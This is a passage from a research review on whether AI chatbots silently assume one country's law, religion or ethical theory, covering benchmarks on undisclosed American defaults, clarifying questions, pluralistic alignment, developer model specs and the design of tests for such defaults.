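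| Trained for utilitarianism | 0.964 | 0.014 | 0.022 |
| Trained for deontology | 0.265 | 0.657 | 0.079 |
| Trained for virtue ethics | 0.207 | 0.207 | 0.586 |

The model initially leaned towards virtue ethics, and training it for either of the other theories replaced that leaning. Training it for virtue ethics only lowered its virtue score below the starting level.

The scores exaggerate the starting lean because they are not shares of choices. If *s* is how often the model's choices match a theory, that theory's score is exp(*s*/τ) divided by the sum of the same expression for all three theories, so a small τ magnifies differences. For utilitarianism to score 0.964 and deontology 0.014, their match rates must differ by 4.23τ. Match rates can't differ by more than 1, so τ is at most 0.24. The starting gap in match rates between virtue ethics and the others was 1.04τ, so it was at most 25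 percentage points.

An and Du suggest that virtue training failed because the model already favoured virtue ethics. That can't be the whole explanation, since the utilitarian result was well above 0.586, which shows that the model had room to improve. Virtue ethics may be harder to learn from examples because it gives fewer definite instructions. *MoReBench* (2025), which tests how well models reason when told which theory to use, found a similar pattern, with average scores of 65.9% for Kant's deontology, 64.8% for utilitarianism and 58.0% for virtue ethics. But An and Du report only one training run per theory, so chance may also have contributed.

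### A stable trait or a product of the test?

If models have a default theory, different tests of similar models should find the same one. Four of these studies tested Alibaba's Qwen models:

| Study | Model | Material | Leading theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farid and colleagues | Qwen3.5 27B | Moral benchmarks in six languages | Utilitarianism, except in Hindi |
| Samway and colleagues | Qwen3 32B | Car with failed brakes | Deontology |
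| An and Du | Qwen3 4B | Dilemmas that divide the theories | Virtue ethics |
| Huang and colleagues | Qwen2.5 72B | Everyday scenarios in four steps | Changes from step to step |

The models differ in size and version, which could explain some of the disagreement. But the choice of dilemmas also affects how a given model reasons. Every model in Samway and colleagues' study gave more deontological reasons when the two groups were the same size and more consequentialist reasons when the sizes differed. If the choice is between one girl and one elderly woman, for example, neither option saves more people. A researcher could therefore make any of these models look more consequentialist by adding dilemmas with unequal groups to the test.

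Other evidence suggests that models do share some lasting tendencies. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) asked people and models to judge the same 500 cases. In some cases, anyone who judged an act wrong also had to say which of ten principles, such as harm, honesty or justice, made it wrong. Three leading models matched the majority human verdict about 88% of the time. The models' choices of principle overlapped at 0.69, where 1 means identical choices, compared with only 0.42 among people. The models therefore have a common way of justifying verdicts that people do not share. The low overlap among people is also a problem for every labelling scheme described here, because if people pick such different principles for the same act, there may be no single correct label to give a model.

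Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, found a constant style of moral reasoning across six dilemmas and 13 models. They sorted responses into the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, and 86% fell into the top two, where people appeal to abstract principles. But utilitarians and deontologists both appeal to them, so responses can share this style and still rely on different theories.

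Evidence from models' internal representations is also limited. *Rule vs. Consequence* (Shi, 2026) found that three models represent questions about rules differently from questions about outcomes, and that shifting this representation changes their judgments. Shi interprets this as sensitivity to how someone asks, not as the adoption of an ethical theory. On 32 newly worded questions, the method identified the type of question 59% of the time, close to chance, while a simple keyword search was right 75% of the time.

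The most direct test uses two thought experiments. In the trolley problem, pulling a lever diverts a runaway trolley from five people to one. In the footbridge case, the only way to save the five is to push someone off a bridge into the trolley's path. A utilitarian who counts only deaths should pull the lever and push the person. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, gave both cases to four OpenAI models in four wordings.

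When the prompt named the trolley problem and asked "Should I pull the lever?", GPT-4o endorsed pulling it in only 14% of its answers. Most of the others were refusals or had no clear verdict. When the prompt described the scene instead, GPT-4o endorsed pulling the lever every time. It never endorsed pushing the person, under any wording. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini endorsed pulling the lever in every answer, but it endorsed pushing the person in 2% to 71% of answers, depending on the wording.

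Himmelreich calls the lever results a utilitarian default. For GPT-4o, that label describes its answers to lever cases better than it describes a general theory, since the model stops giving the utilitarian answer when saving five people means pushing one. Many people answer the same way, and philosophers have spent decades looking for a principle that would justify this pattern. A model could have learned both answers from what people write about these cases, without reasoning from any theory.

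## Do models say which framework they have used?

Most experiments on defaults record which framework a model uses, but not whether the model says so. The few researchers who have measured whether models say so have mostly looked at American rules, or at whether a model asks a question when a request is incomplete.

### Five replies to one question

Suppose the daughter asks how her father's estate of 120,000 will be divided and doesn't mention where he lived or what he believed. A chatbot could reply in any of these ways:

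| Form | Sample reply |
|---|---|
| Asking | "Where did your father live, and did he follow a religion with its own inheritance rules?" |
| Naming the assumption | "Assuming your father was domiciled in England or Wales, your mother inherits everything." |
| Comparing | "In England and Wales, your mother inherits everything. Under India's Hindu Succession Act, you get 40,000 each. Under Sunni rules, your mother gets 15,000, your brother 70,000 and you 35,000." |
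| Vague warning | "Your mother inherits everything, but rules vary from place to place, so check the ones that apply to you." |
| Nothing | "Your mother inherits everything." |

If the chatbot names its assumption, she can check it against where her father lived. The vague warning would be just as true after an answer based on Indian law or Sunni rules, so she can't tell from it which rules the chatbot used. To find out, she would have to research the question she had just asked, so the warning barely helps her. It does help someone who thought inheritance worked the same way everywhere, though less so if the chatbot adds it to every legal answer.

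A model can also ask a clarifying question and still not mention another framework that could apply. Suppose it asks the Muslim family in London where the father lived, learns that he lived in London, and applies English law. It still hasn't told them that Islamic rules would divide the money differently.

A reply can name the framework it uses, such as English law, and also ask for a missing fact, such as where the father lived. Wang and Suresh recommend that models ask for the location when the answer depends on it. If a model answers before the user has given a location, they want it to state at the start which country's rules it has assumed.

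### What counts as an undisclosed American answer

*WildSEEK* contains 3,077 English questions that people had asked chatbots about health, money, law, religion and other subjects. The researchers call 1,162 of them *factoid* questions, which a single source can settle, and 1,915 *analytical* questions, which need judgment or advice. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered with and without web search, and a smaller model, GPT-5.4 mini, graded the answers. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since released newer models.

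The grader first checks whether the question establishes a country. Only explicit cues count, such as the name of an American state, the W-2 tax form or Britain's NHS. If there are none, the grader looks for American features in the answer, including American regulators named as the main authorities, dollar amounts given as universal norms, and American licensing schemes or employment law presented as standard. For example, someone asked whether government agencies hire trainee appraisers, and the answer listed the IRS and the Army Corps of Engineers and recommended USAJOBS.gov.

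Under the rubric, an answer with such features fails unless it prominently says that the information is American or prompts the user to verify local rules. An answer could therefore tell a reader in Nairobi that banks insure deposits up to $250,000, add "check your local rules", and pass without saying that the figure is American.

An answer also passes if it defaults to another country's norms without saying so. For example, an answer that applied British employment law without naming Britain would contain no American features, so the grader would not fail it.

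### Failure rates with and without search

The table shows the percentage of answers that failed.

| Question type | Web search | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factoid | Off | 4.9 | 14.2 | 10.6 |
| Factoid | On | 8.0 | 9.1 | 21.0 |
| Analytical | Off | 3.0 | 13.4 | 9.5 |
| Analytical | On | 10.2 | 9.5 | 20.6 |

Without search, the average failure rate was 9.9% for factoid questions and 8.7% for analytical ones, and the difference was not significant for any model. Search had a larger effect, raising the overall rate from 9.1% to 13.1%, although it lowered Gemini's.

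The researchers expected search to help, and they used a one-sided test that could detect only a reduction in failures. The reduction was significant for Gemini. They report no significant result for the other two models, but the test could not have detected an increase. With search, Claude's failure rate roughly doubled, and GPT-5.4's more than tripled on analytical questions. Changes that large across more than a thousand questions are unlikely to be due to chance.

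Consulting more sources didn't prevent the problem. On analytical questions, Claude drew on 10,033 different websites and GPT-5.4 on 1,338, yet Claude failed about twice as often, possibly because searches in English return many American pages and the model repeats what it finds. The study did not test this explanation.

The 9% failure rate covers many questions that have the same answer in every country, such as whether the lithium batteries in e-cigarettes can explode. A sensible answer to one of these passes automatically, so the 91% pass rate does not measure how often models disclose their framework. The failure rate among questions that depend on a country must be higher than 9%.

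The disclosure rate could be almost anything, because the failures include only the answers that used American rules without disclosing it. Suppose that 90 of 1,000 answers fail. If 300 answers used American rules, 210 of them disclosed it in some way, or 70%. If only 100 used them, 10 disclosed it, or 10%. Readers could tell these cases apart only if the researchers reported how many answers passed because of a caveat.

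The grading is also less certain for this criterion than for the others. Two of the researchers labelled a sample by hand, and their agreement on American bias, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.28 at first and 0.40 after discussion, the lowest of the five criteria for which they report agreement. One of them then settled the remaining disputes. Some cases are hard to judge. For example, one answer to a question about the easiest way to make the most money suggested Craigslist and the delivery service DoorDash, which are American companies but not a legal framework.

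The model judge matched the final human labels on 83% of only 31 answers. Because it is wrong about one time in six, it can't precisely measure a failure rate of one in eleven. The comparisons between models and between search settings are more reliable than the rates, provided the judge makes similar mistakes for each model and setting.

### Questions that depend on where the user lives

*LUCid* (Okite, Misra and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots use what a person has revealed in earlier conversations. In one case, a user asks which of "our banks" has the best interest rates. The user had mentioned in an earlier conversation that they sat on a panel of community leaders based in Bengaluru, so the right answer is about Indian banks.

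As a baseline, four models answered the questions without seeing any earlier conversation. The reported percentages imply that 419 questions depended on location. Most answers to those questions assumed a Western country, usually the United States. Okite and colleagues write that the models did this instead of acknowledging that the country was unclear or asking which one applied.

They do not report how often a model acknowledged the ambiguity or asked for clarification. Their chart sorts answers by country and adds two categories for generic answers, but none for requests for clarification. The model judge had to pick the country an answer seemed most tailored to, "all of the above" or "none of the above". A reply that asked where the user lived would probably count as "none of the above", along with answers about a country that wasn't on the list. An open comparison of countries could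 count as "all of the above".

The accuracy scores have the same limitation, because a model that asked for the user's country would also have been counted as missing. Without context, only 8% to 11% of answers suited the user's country. When the prompt stated the country, at least 99% did, so lack of knowledge doesn't explain the low scores.

When the models had access to the one earlier conversation that hinted at the user's country, between 73% and 95% of their answers suited that country. Memory could therefore make some clarifying questions unnecessary, but a model that infers the country still has to tell the user which one it assumed. Gemini 3 Flash told the user with the banking question that its answer was for someone based in Bengaluru, so a user who had since moved to London could have corrected it.

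### Do models ask when something is missing?

*Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) compared models' ability to recognise an ambiguous question with their tendency to ask about it. It used 1,000 general-knowledge questions, of which 575 were ambiguous. Some of these didn't specify a place. For example, the question of when *MasterChef Junior* started in 2018 has different answers for the United States and Britain.

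When asked to judge whether a question was ambiguous, most of the ten models recognised 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When the models had to answer the same questions, even those that asked for clarification most often did so only about 5% of the time. Giving them relevant Wikipedia passages made them ask even less. Su and Cardie suggest that models treat the passages as a sign that the question is answerable. A model that finds an American page through web search may likewise stop considering which country the user is in.

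The gap between recognising and asking is probably smaller than it looks. The models called many clear questions ambiguous, so part of their success at recognising ambiguous questions came from overusing the label. The instructions in the answering test were to answer directly, which discourages clarifying questions. The models were also old, from the generation of GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5.

Some newer models ask questions more often when they have a tool for it. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave three models incomplete office tasks at a simulated company, with 100 sessions each. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 first asked 43% of the way through the work and Claude halfway through. By then, an agent drafting an employment contract could have written half of it under the wrong country's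 law.

More recent models still differ widely in how well they handle tasks that need clarification. *NFTBench* (2026) tests agents on tasks involving NFTs, digital tokens that record who owns something such as an artwork. Ten of the 15 models solved at most three of the ten synthetic tasks that called for a clarifying question, although 12 models solved more than 70% of the synthetic tasks they could carry out without asking. Claude Opus 5.5 and a DeepSeek model had the same overall score, 194 of 213 tasks, but Opus succeeded on 11 of the 13 that called for clarification and DeepSeek on only six.

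Research agents have the same weakness. Wen and colleagues removed details such as the place or period from research questions and gave them to three agents, one of which ran on GPT-5.4. The agents had trouble detecting that something was missing, and when they did, they often went ahead without asking about it.

None of these tests required a choice between laws or religions, so they show how readily models ask in general. They also differ in what they count as a good reply. For underspecified questions, *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test of whether models hold back when they should, accepts a request for clarification or a statement that covers several perspectives. It rejects a single answer with no disclaimer. If the five sample replies used American law instead of English law, the scoring schemes would probably treat them like this:

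| Form | *WildSEEK* | *AbstentionBench* | Su and Cardie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking | Pass | Pass | Clarifying question |
| Naming the assumption | Pass | Unclear | Direct answer |
| Comparing | Pass | Pass | Direct answer |
| Vague warning | Pass | Unclear | Direct answer |
| Nothing | Fail | Fail | Direct answer |

A model that always named its assumption would therefore get a perfect score in the first column and count as never asking in the last, so a low rate of clarifying questions is not by itself evidence that a model assumes a framework without saying so.

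### What instructions and training can change

Instructions can easily keep a model from saying which framework it has used. Wang and Suresh found that requiring a single best response almost eliminated comparisons of several countries. Instructions can also make a model hold back from answering, as a sterner warning did with GPT-4o on questions about Islamic law.

*Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) uses an instruction that encourages disclosure, both as a prompt and in training. The model must look for different ways to read a question and, if it finds any, list up to five readings with an answer to each. The daughter would get the comparing reply if the model noticed that her question depends on a country and a religion. The instruction mentions ambiguity in terminology, scope and intent, but not jurisdiction.

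Su and Cardie suspect that ordinary training discourages clarifying questions, because it rewards replies that people rate as helpful and a question may seem less helpful than an answer. They propose rewarding models for revealing ambiguity but did not train any this way. No published experiment appears to test whether training makes models disclose which law, religious school or ethical theory they have assumed.

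### Do readers notice an unstated assumption?

No published experiment appears to have tested whether people notice when an answer relies on an unstated legal, religious or cultural framework. Wang and Suresh studied only the models' answers and left the effects on users to later work.

The closest evidence comes from ordinary mistakes. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to label 100,000 English conversations with ChatGPT from 2023 and 2024. The model labeled 63% of the conversations as containing some kind of failure, and in 79% of those the user gave no overt sign of a problem. One of the most common types was the *silent mismatch*, in which the chatbot addresses a goal other than the user's, but plausibly enough that neither side mentions it. Answering a Lucknow family's inheritance question with English law would fit that description.

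The 79% figure overstates how often people fail to notice mistakes. In 63% of the conversations, the user sent only one message, so the transcript could not show a reaction. Among longer conversations, the figure for invisible failures fell to 50%. Even in those, a user who notices a mistake may leave without mentioning it.

Potts and Sudhof also had newer models answer 2,000 of the old messages and found that failures were rarer but still mostly invisible. These were all single-message conversations, and no user saw the new answers, so the finding that failures were still mostly invisible isn't evidence about users.

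Interviews suggest why a reader might not object. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) studied *dark patterns*, features that manipulate or pressure users, in chatbots. Some participants assumed that odd behaviour was just how the software worked. One, who rated their own knowledge of AI at two out of five, dismissed concerns about a potentially biased suggestion because they considered it "objective fact". Someone who reads a chatbot's answer this way is unlikely to ask which country it applies to.

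Checking an answer's citations may not expose the assumption either, because a report on the wrong country's law can have accurate citations throughout. When Wen and colleagues removed details from research questions, the agents' reports met the original need less well, but how often the cited documents supported the claims did not change significantly. GPT-5.4 and Claude more often presented American rules as universal when web search was on, and *WildSEEK* cites earlier research showing that people trust chatbots' answers more in that setting.

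## What should a model do when several frameworks could apply?

A worker writes to a chatbot in Spanish: "My boss fired me yesterday for no reason, after three years. What can I claim, and how long do I have?" In Spain, she has 20 working days to challenge the dismissal. In Chile, she has 60 working days, and in Mexico two months. Compensation differs much less. After three years, it starts at about three months' pay for an unjustified dismissal in each of these countries. If the chatbot assumes the wrong country, it could get the sum nearly right but still cause her to miss the deadline and lose her claim.

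### Five policies for one message

The model could ask where the user works before it answers. It could assume the most likely country and name it, or set out several countries' rules. It could also use whichever framework the user asks for, or work out which one has the closest connection to the facts, as a court does.

| Policy | Delay | Length | Privacy | Main risk of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
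| Ask first | One exchange, every time | One line | User must reveal a country, or a religion | User leaves with no answer |
| Name the likeliest | One exchange if the guess is wrong | A few extra words | Nothing new to reveal | User overlooks the label |
| Present several | None | Grows with each framework | Nothing new to reveal | User's own country is missing |
| Follow the user's choice | None once the user has chosen | Short | User reveals an interest, not an identity | The chosen rules may not bind anyone |
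| Closest connection | Several questions, unless the facts are known | Short, plus reasons | User reveals the most | Model misreads a fact or misapplies the rule |

The first two policies are close rivals. Suppose the model's guess is right with probability *p*. A user who gets the wrong country's law overlooks the label with probability *m*. An extra exchange costs *c*, and acting on the wrong law costs *L*. The expected costs are:

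Asking = *c*

Naming = (1 − *p*) × [(1 − *m*)*c* + *mL*]

Mexico has roughly a quarter of the world's native Spanish speakers, so if language is the only clue, *p* is about 0.25. If one user in 20 overlooks the label, asking is better whenever a mistake would be worse for the user than about eight extra exchanges. With a strong hint, such as a mention of Chile's labour inspectorate, *p* might be 0.95, and the threshold rises to about 380 exchanges. Losing a claim to three months' pay is worse than even that, so the model should still ask. A mistake about how much to tip matters much less, so the model should name a country and answer.

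The value of *m* is invented because there are no experiments on readers to base it on. The formula also assumes that everyone replies to a question, and some people will give up. The model can avoid much of this problem by answering and asking in the same message. For example, it can tell the worker to keep her dismissal letter and act within 20 working days, which meets all three deadlines, and then ask which country she works in. This only works for rules that differ in strictness. It wouldn't work for the father's estate, because no division would satisfy English, Hindu and Sunni law at once.

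Presenting several frameworks works badly for the dismissal question, because the answer would have to cover about 20 Spanish-speaking countries. It is the best policy for the Muslim family in London, who have two sets of rules to consider. It also works well for a question on which the four Sunni schools differ, if the user hasn't named a school.

The user's own choice carries more weight in religion and ethics than in law. A worker in Chile doesn't gain rights under Spanish law by preferring it. But someone can ask for the Sunni division of an estate without telling the chatbot what they believe, which matters in places where revealing a conversion is dangerous.

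Following the closest connection works best when a cross-border case comes with plenty of facts and an established rule. Suppose the worker lived in Madrid and worked from home for a Mexican company. European choice-of-law rules start with the country where an employee habitually works, and a contract clause choosing Mexican law could not remove the mandatory protections of Spanish law. GPT-5 applied the choice-of-law rule it was given in all of Posner and Saran's main runs, so getting the facts may be harder than applying the rule. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) warns that a model must also distinguish which court may hear a case from which country's law governs it. If the model had only the worker's two sentences, it would need to ask for more facts before it could follow this policy.

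### Which kind of pluralism answers which case

A model can be pluralistic in at least three ways, which *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines separately. One is *Overton pluralism*, in which a model gives all the reasonable answers to a question. It is named after the Overton window, the range of opinions the public finds acceptable. An answer counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if large parts of the population agree with it. It counts as correct if someone can verify it conclusively or if almost everyone agrees with it.

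This fits the family deciding whether to lie to a mother with dementia, since thoughtful people defend both options. It fits the worker less well, because different deadlines in Chile and Spain don't reflect a disagreement. She has one correct deadline, and the model lacks only the fact that would identify it.

Someone also has to decide which answers the model should include. Sorensen and colleagues suggest surveying a population and setting a minimum level of support, but the views of a small religious school of thought could fall below that level even on questions about its own followers. If the range of answers is too wide, the model gives weak views the same standing as strong ones. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each answer has, though they note that models struggle to do this.

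*Steerable pluralism* is a model's ability to faithfully reflect a perspective specified for it, such as an ethical theory or a culture. A model needs this ability when the user chooses the framework. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a change in the answer isn't enough, because the new answer has to be faithful to the perspective. The early Anthropic model's answers moved towards Russian opinion but overshot it, so they weren't faithful.

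Naming a population may still leave several answers open. Sorensen and colleagues observe that an ethical theory may give one answer to a dilemma that divides a group's members, and they suggest an Overton window for the group. A model advising the guest in Japan could describe both what hosts usually expect and how their opinions differ.

Under *distributional pluralism*, a model gives each answer as often as people in some reference population do:

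*P*_M(*y* | *x*, *g*) ≈ *P*_H(*y* | *x*, *g*)

Here *x* is the question, *y* an answer and *g* the population. *P*_M is the model's probability of giving the answer, and *P*_H is the share of people who give it. A researcher simulating a survey needs *P*_M to match *P*_H, but a model that does this makes a poor adviser. Suppose half of a chatbot's Spanish-speaking users live in Mexico and a quarter each in Spain and Chile. If the model chose a country's law at random in those proportions, it would be right for 0.5² + 0.25² + 0.25² = 37.5% of users. If it always chose Mexican law, it would be right for 50%. Matching the shares can never do better than always choosing the most common country, because the sum of the squared shares never exceeds the largest share.

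Sorensen and colleagues report evidence that standard alignment training may reduce distributional pluralism, which is how closely a model's answers match the spread of views in a population. That would be a defect in a survey simulator, but it may not matter much in a chatbot that gives advice. They acknowledge that a general chatbot has no obvious population to match.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

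Several developers now publish documents describing how their models should behave. In *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs*, Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) observe that there is little independent guidance on writing such documents. Two of the developers' documents are relevant to silent defaults.

*Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic released in January 2026, says that on contested questions Claude should give balanced information in neutral language and generally not volunteer an opinion. A business that builds on Claude can change this default. Anthropic also wants Claude to act, where feasible, in ways that people from many traditions could reasonably accept, and to avoid flattening the differences between them.

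When a message leaves out context, Anthropic suggests that Claude imagine everyone who might plausibly send it and choose the response that would be best across the whole group. This exercise is mainly for deciding whether to help with risky requests, but it also applies to the worker's question. People in Madrid, Santiago and Mexico City could all send her message, and replying only "you have two months" would make some of them miss their deadline.

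Under the constitution's protections for users, a business can't direct Claude to discriminate illegally against them or to violate consumer protection law. These laws vary by country, so Claude would still have to determine which country's law applies.

OpenAI revised the Model Spec, its guidance for models, on 29 October 2026. The revision reorganises the guidance around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent, according to OpenAI's announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. It also adds a subsection on considering context carefully and a default of following relevant social norms, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

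In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compares the new text with the old. By his summary, a model facing an ambiguous question should cover all the plausible interpretations if possible and seek clarification as needed. It may raise consequences that a user has overlooked, but it should not treat its prediction of the user's eventual decision as the decision itself. OpenAI also now puts more emphasis on "violating applicable laws" among the harms that its highest-ranking rules should prevent, though that phrase doesn't specify which laws apply.

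The guidance on context could discourage a model from disclosing which norms it has assumed. As Mowshowitz describes it, a model should use what it knows about a user silently or naturally when it can. This makes sense for someone's preferred tone. But a model might remember that the worker once lived in Chile and silently apply Chilean law after she has moved to Spain, where her deadline is a third as long. She couldn't correct the mistake because she wouldn't know which law the model had applied.

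The previous version was more explicit about contested values than these summaries of the new one. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) advised models to present laws, social norms and cultural perspectives, without taking a stance, on moral questions where thoughtful people disagree. It still told them to call violations of fundamental human rights wrong. OpenAI also promised to be transparent when it significantly adapts its models' behaviour because of local laws. That would inform the public about a change in the model, but it wouldn't tell the worker which law her answer used. Mowshowitz considers the two versions similar in philosophy and in practice.

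Both companies admit that their models don't always behave as intended. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". The failure rates in *WildSEEK* are therefore better evidence of what users see than either document.

### Giving a rule content through cases

"Relevant norms" and "applicable laws" are vague, and longer definitions would contain vague words of their own. In *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning*, Caputo (2024) draws on legal theory for another way to make such rules specific. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart imagined a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule clearly covers cars, but it is less clear whether it covers a bicycle, an ambulance or a military truck mounted as a memorial. Hart thought that a word has a settled core of meaning with disputed cases around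 it. When a judge decides a disputed case, the decision guides later ones, so the rule becomes more specific with use.

Caputo also borrows the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea of an *incompletely theorized agreement*, in which people agree on what to do in a particular case even though their reasons are incompatible. The utilitarian and the contractualist who both accept the lie to the dying mother have such an agreement. These agreements seem common, judging by how often people in Machidon and colleagues' study gave different reasons for calling an act wrong.

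Caputo proposes using both ideas when developers consult the public. Anthropic once had people vote on principles for a model and adopted those with majority support, even where a substantial minority objected. Caputo would also have a language model generate example cases for each principle a person supports, and the person would mark those that fit what they meant. Researchers could then look for people who chose different principles but decided the cases alike.

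Examples for the principle "name the country when the answer depends on it" might include the worker's deadline, the boiling point of water, the right tip in a restaurant, and a question from someone who mentions their NHS doctor. One person may support disclosure out of respect for other cultures and another because they want accurate answers, yet both could label the examples the same way. A developer could train on those labels without settling why disclosure matters.

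The proposal is untested, and Caputo names several problems with it. A language model may generate mostly typical cases, though unusual ones would be more informative. Developers would have to decide how much weight an earlier decision carries. Some disputes are about the higher values themselves, and cases won't resolve them. The dispute over the sister's share of the inheritance is one of these, because people disagree about the outcome as well as the reasons for it.

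### Which law should a law-following AI follow?

A chatbot can describe three countries' rules for firing an employee in one reply, but an agent that carries out the firing has to act under one of them. In 2025, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argued for *law-following AI*, agents that refuse to break the law even when instructed to. This leaves open which place's law the agent should follow. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026), a survey O'Keefe co-wrote, sets out the options: the law of the place where the agent operates, where its servers are, where its developer, deployer or user is, or where the people it affects are.

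For example, suppose a company in Santiago tells an agent to dismiss a designer who works in Madrid. The agent's developer is in California, and the agent runs on servers in Virginia. Virginia generally lets employers dismiss people without giving a reason, but Spanish law requires a written notice that states the grounds. In this case, the affected person's location is a much better test than the servers' location, which would let any company escape Spanish employment law by renting computers elsewhere. European choice-of-law rules would also start with the affected person's location.

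Following the law of the people affected doesn't work in every case. In the Yahoo! dispute, people in both France and the United States were affected, and the two countries' laws conflicted. An agent that had to obey every affected person's law would end up following the strictest rule in the world on each subject.

Kolt and colleagues also ask whether legislators, courts, developers or users should decide which country's law an agent follows. Leaving it to users would defeat the purpose, because the company in Santiago would pick whichever law let it do as it liked. On the technical side, they suggest legal databases that the system can consult, jurisdiction rules in the system prompt, and real-time location data. Location data would save the system from having to ask the user, but it would reduce the user's privacy and can point to the wrong law. For example, it would place a Chilean worker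 on holiday in Madrid under Spanish law.

Even a correctly chosen law may not deserve obedience. Kolt and colleagues treat legal compliance as a minimum, and their argument for it depends on legitimate institutions having made the rules. An agent would then need a test of legitimacy, much like the courts' public policy exception.

### When deference hurts the weaker members of a group

Respecting a group's norms can mean siding with whoever has power inside it. The political theorist Ayelet Shachar calls this problem the *paradox of multicultural vulnerability* in *Multicultural Jurisdictions* (2001). A state that hands authority to a minority group may protect the group from outsiders while leaving some of its members, often women, worse off. *Santa Clara Pueblo v Martinez* (1978) concerned a Native American tribe in New Mexico that admitted the children of men who married outsiders but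 not the children of women who did. The US Supreme Court held that federal courts could not hear a mother's challenge to the rule. The decision protected the tribe's self-government but left her children without membership.

This objection is most damaging to the policy of following the user's choice. Suppose the brother, not the daughter, writes to the chatbot and asks for the division under Sunni rules alone. His choice of framework also affects his sister and mother, but his sister never learns that English law would give the whole estate to their mother.

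A family may act on a chatbot's description of norms even though the chatbot has no power to enforce them, and the person who loses may not have anyone else to ask. Shachar usefully proposes dividing authority so that neither the state nor the group controls every part of a dispute. For instance, a religious body might decide whether a couple are married in its eyes, while the state decides how they share their property. Members could also turn to the other authority at defined points if the first one failed them.

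A chatbot can borrow part of this. It can answer the brother under Sunni rules and add, in one sentence, that local civil law divides the estate differently and gives his sister and mother rights. This doesn't solve the whole problem, since a woman who relies on civil law against her family's wishes may lose her family. Still, the sister can consult a chatbot privately, which she may not be able to do with a lawyer or religious scholar who knows her relatives.

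### A floor of rights is also a framework

Many people think a model should defer to local norms only when those norms respect a minimum of human rights. OpenAI's 2025 text set such a minimum. The objection is that somebody chose the minimum, so a model that applies it is using one framework to judge the others. Galán and Patterson made much the same objection when they accused Berman of passing off liberalism as pluralism.

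The objection is correct that a floor, meaning a minimum standard the model applies everywhere, reflects a choice of norms, but so does having no floor. A model that always defers to the local majority applies the principle that local majorities should prevail, which many local people reject. Since the model can't avoid taking a position, it makes more sense to ask how widely people accept the floor and whether the model's answers disclose it.

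Wide acceptance helps with the clearest cases, such as slavery and torture, which almost every government condemns, at least officially. Agreement is weaker on the subjects in this dispute. Nearly every country has joined the United Nations convention on discrimination against women, but some, such as the United Arab Emirates, joined with a reservation to protect Islamic inheritance rules. Including equal inheritance in the floor would mean rejecting a rule that many Muslims consider binding, but leaving it out would do nothing for the daughter.

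The model can treat explaining a rule differently from helping to impose it. It can accurately tell the daughter that Sunni rules give her half her brother's share, and refuse to help her brother hide the estate from her. A floor on assistance excludes far fewer norms than a floor on description would. When the model does refuse, it should follow Berman's advice and say that it is refusing and why.

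### Keeping caveats from making answers useless

Naming the framework in the answer itself adds little length. "In Chile, you have 60 working days" is only two words longer than "You have 60 working days", and it lets a reader in Spain see that the deadline doesn't apply to her. Vague warnings and long comparisons are much harder to justify. If a model attached a warning to every answer that depends on a country, religion or theory, people would soon stop reading the warnings. Long comparisons could bury the deadline a worker needs under paragraphs about jurisdictions.

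The model can also leave out a label when the gap isn't material, in Yadav and colleagues' sense, because another plausible framework would give much the same answer. If the worker wanted only a rough figure for her compensation after three years, the model could give it without a label, but it would still need to label the deadline. Once she has confirmed that she works in Chile, the model can drop the label until she mentions, say, a job she did in Argentina. If a law firm's system prompt specifies its clients' country, the model can omit most labels, provided the clients know which country that is.

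## How should a test of silent defaults be built?

A developer who wants a model to name the country whose rules its answers assume needs a way to check whether it does. Wang and Suresh recorded which country's rules an answer used, *WildSEEK* penalised undisclosed American rules, and many tests of law and religion named the framework to check whether models knew it. No published test appears to combine these parts. The design below combines them, and its two scores are proposals, not established measures.

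### Questions whose answers reveal the framework

In a good test question, the answer shows which framework the model used. A question about the fired worker's deadline works because Spain, Chile and Mexico each set a different one, whereas her compensation is much the same in all three. When answers coincide, researchers have to correct for it afterwards, as Mor-Lan and colleagues did by subtracting the American answers they expected by coincidence. Dropping questions on which the frameworks agree is simpler, but it leaves questions on which they disagree more than usual, so a rate measured on them will probably exceed the rate in ordinary use.

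Each framework needs its own expert to write the answer and another to check it. For LocQA, a second annotator checked every local answer, and the researchers then reviewed the discrepancies. Answers also need dates, because laws can change. An answer key that still contained Kansas's cap on damages would cause a correct answer to be marked wrong.

People don't always agree on whether a question depends on place. *XLQA* (2025), a multilingual question-answering test, had annotators mark a question as locale-sensitive if its correct answer could differ by region, culture or country while its meaning stayed the same. All three annotators agreed on this label for 88.3% of the English questions and 80.5% of the Arabic ones. In each of the seven languages, they agreed less often on this label than on whether an answer was correct. Questions that divide annotators are poorly suited to a main score,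 though a researcher could report them separately.

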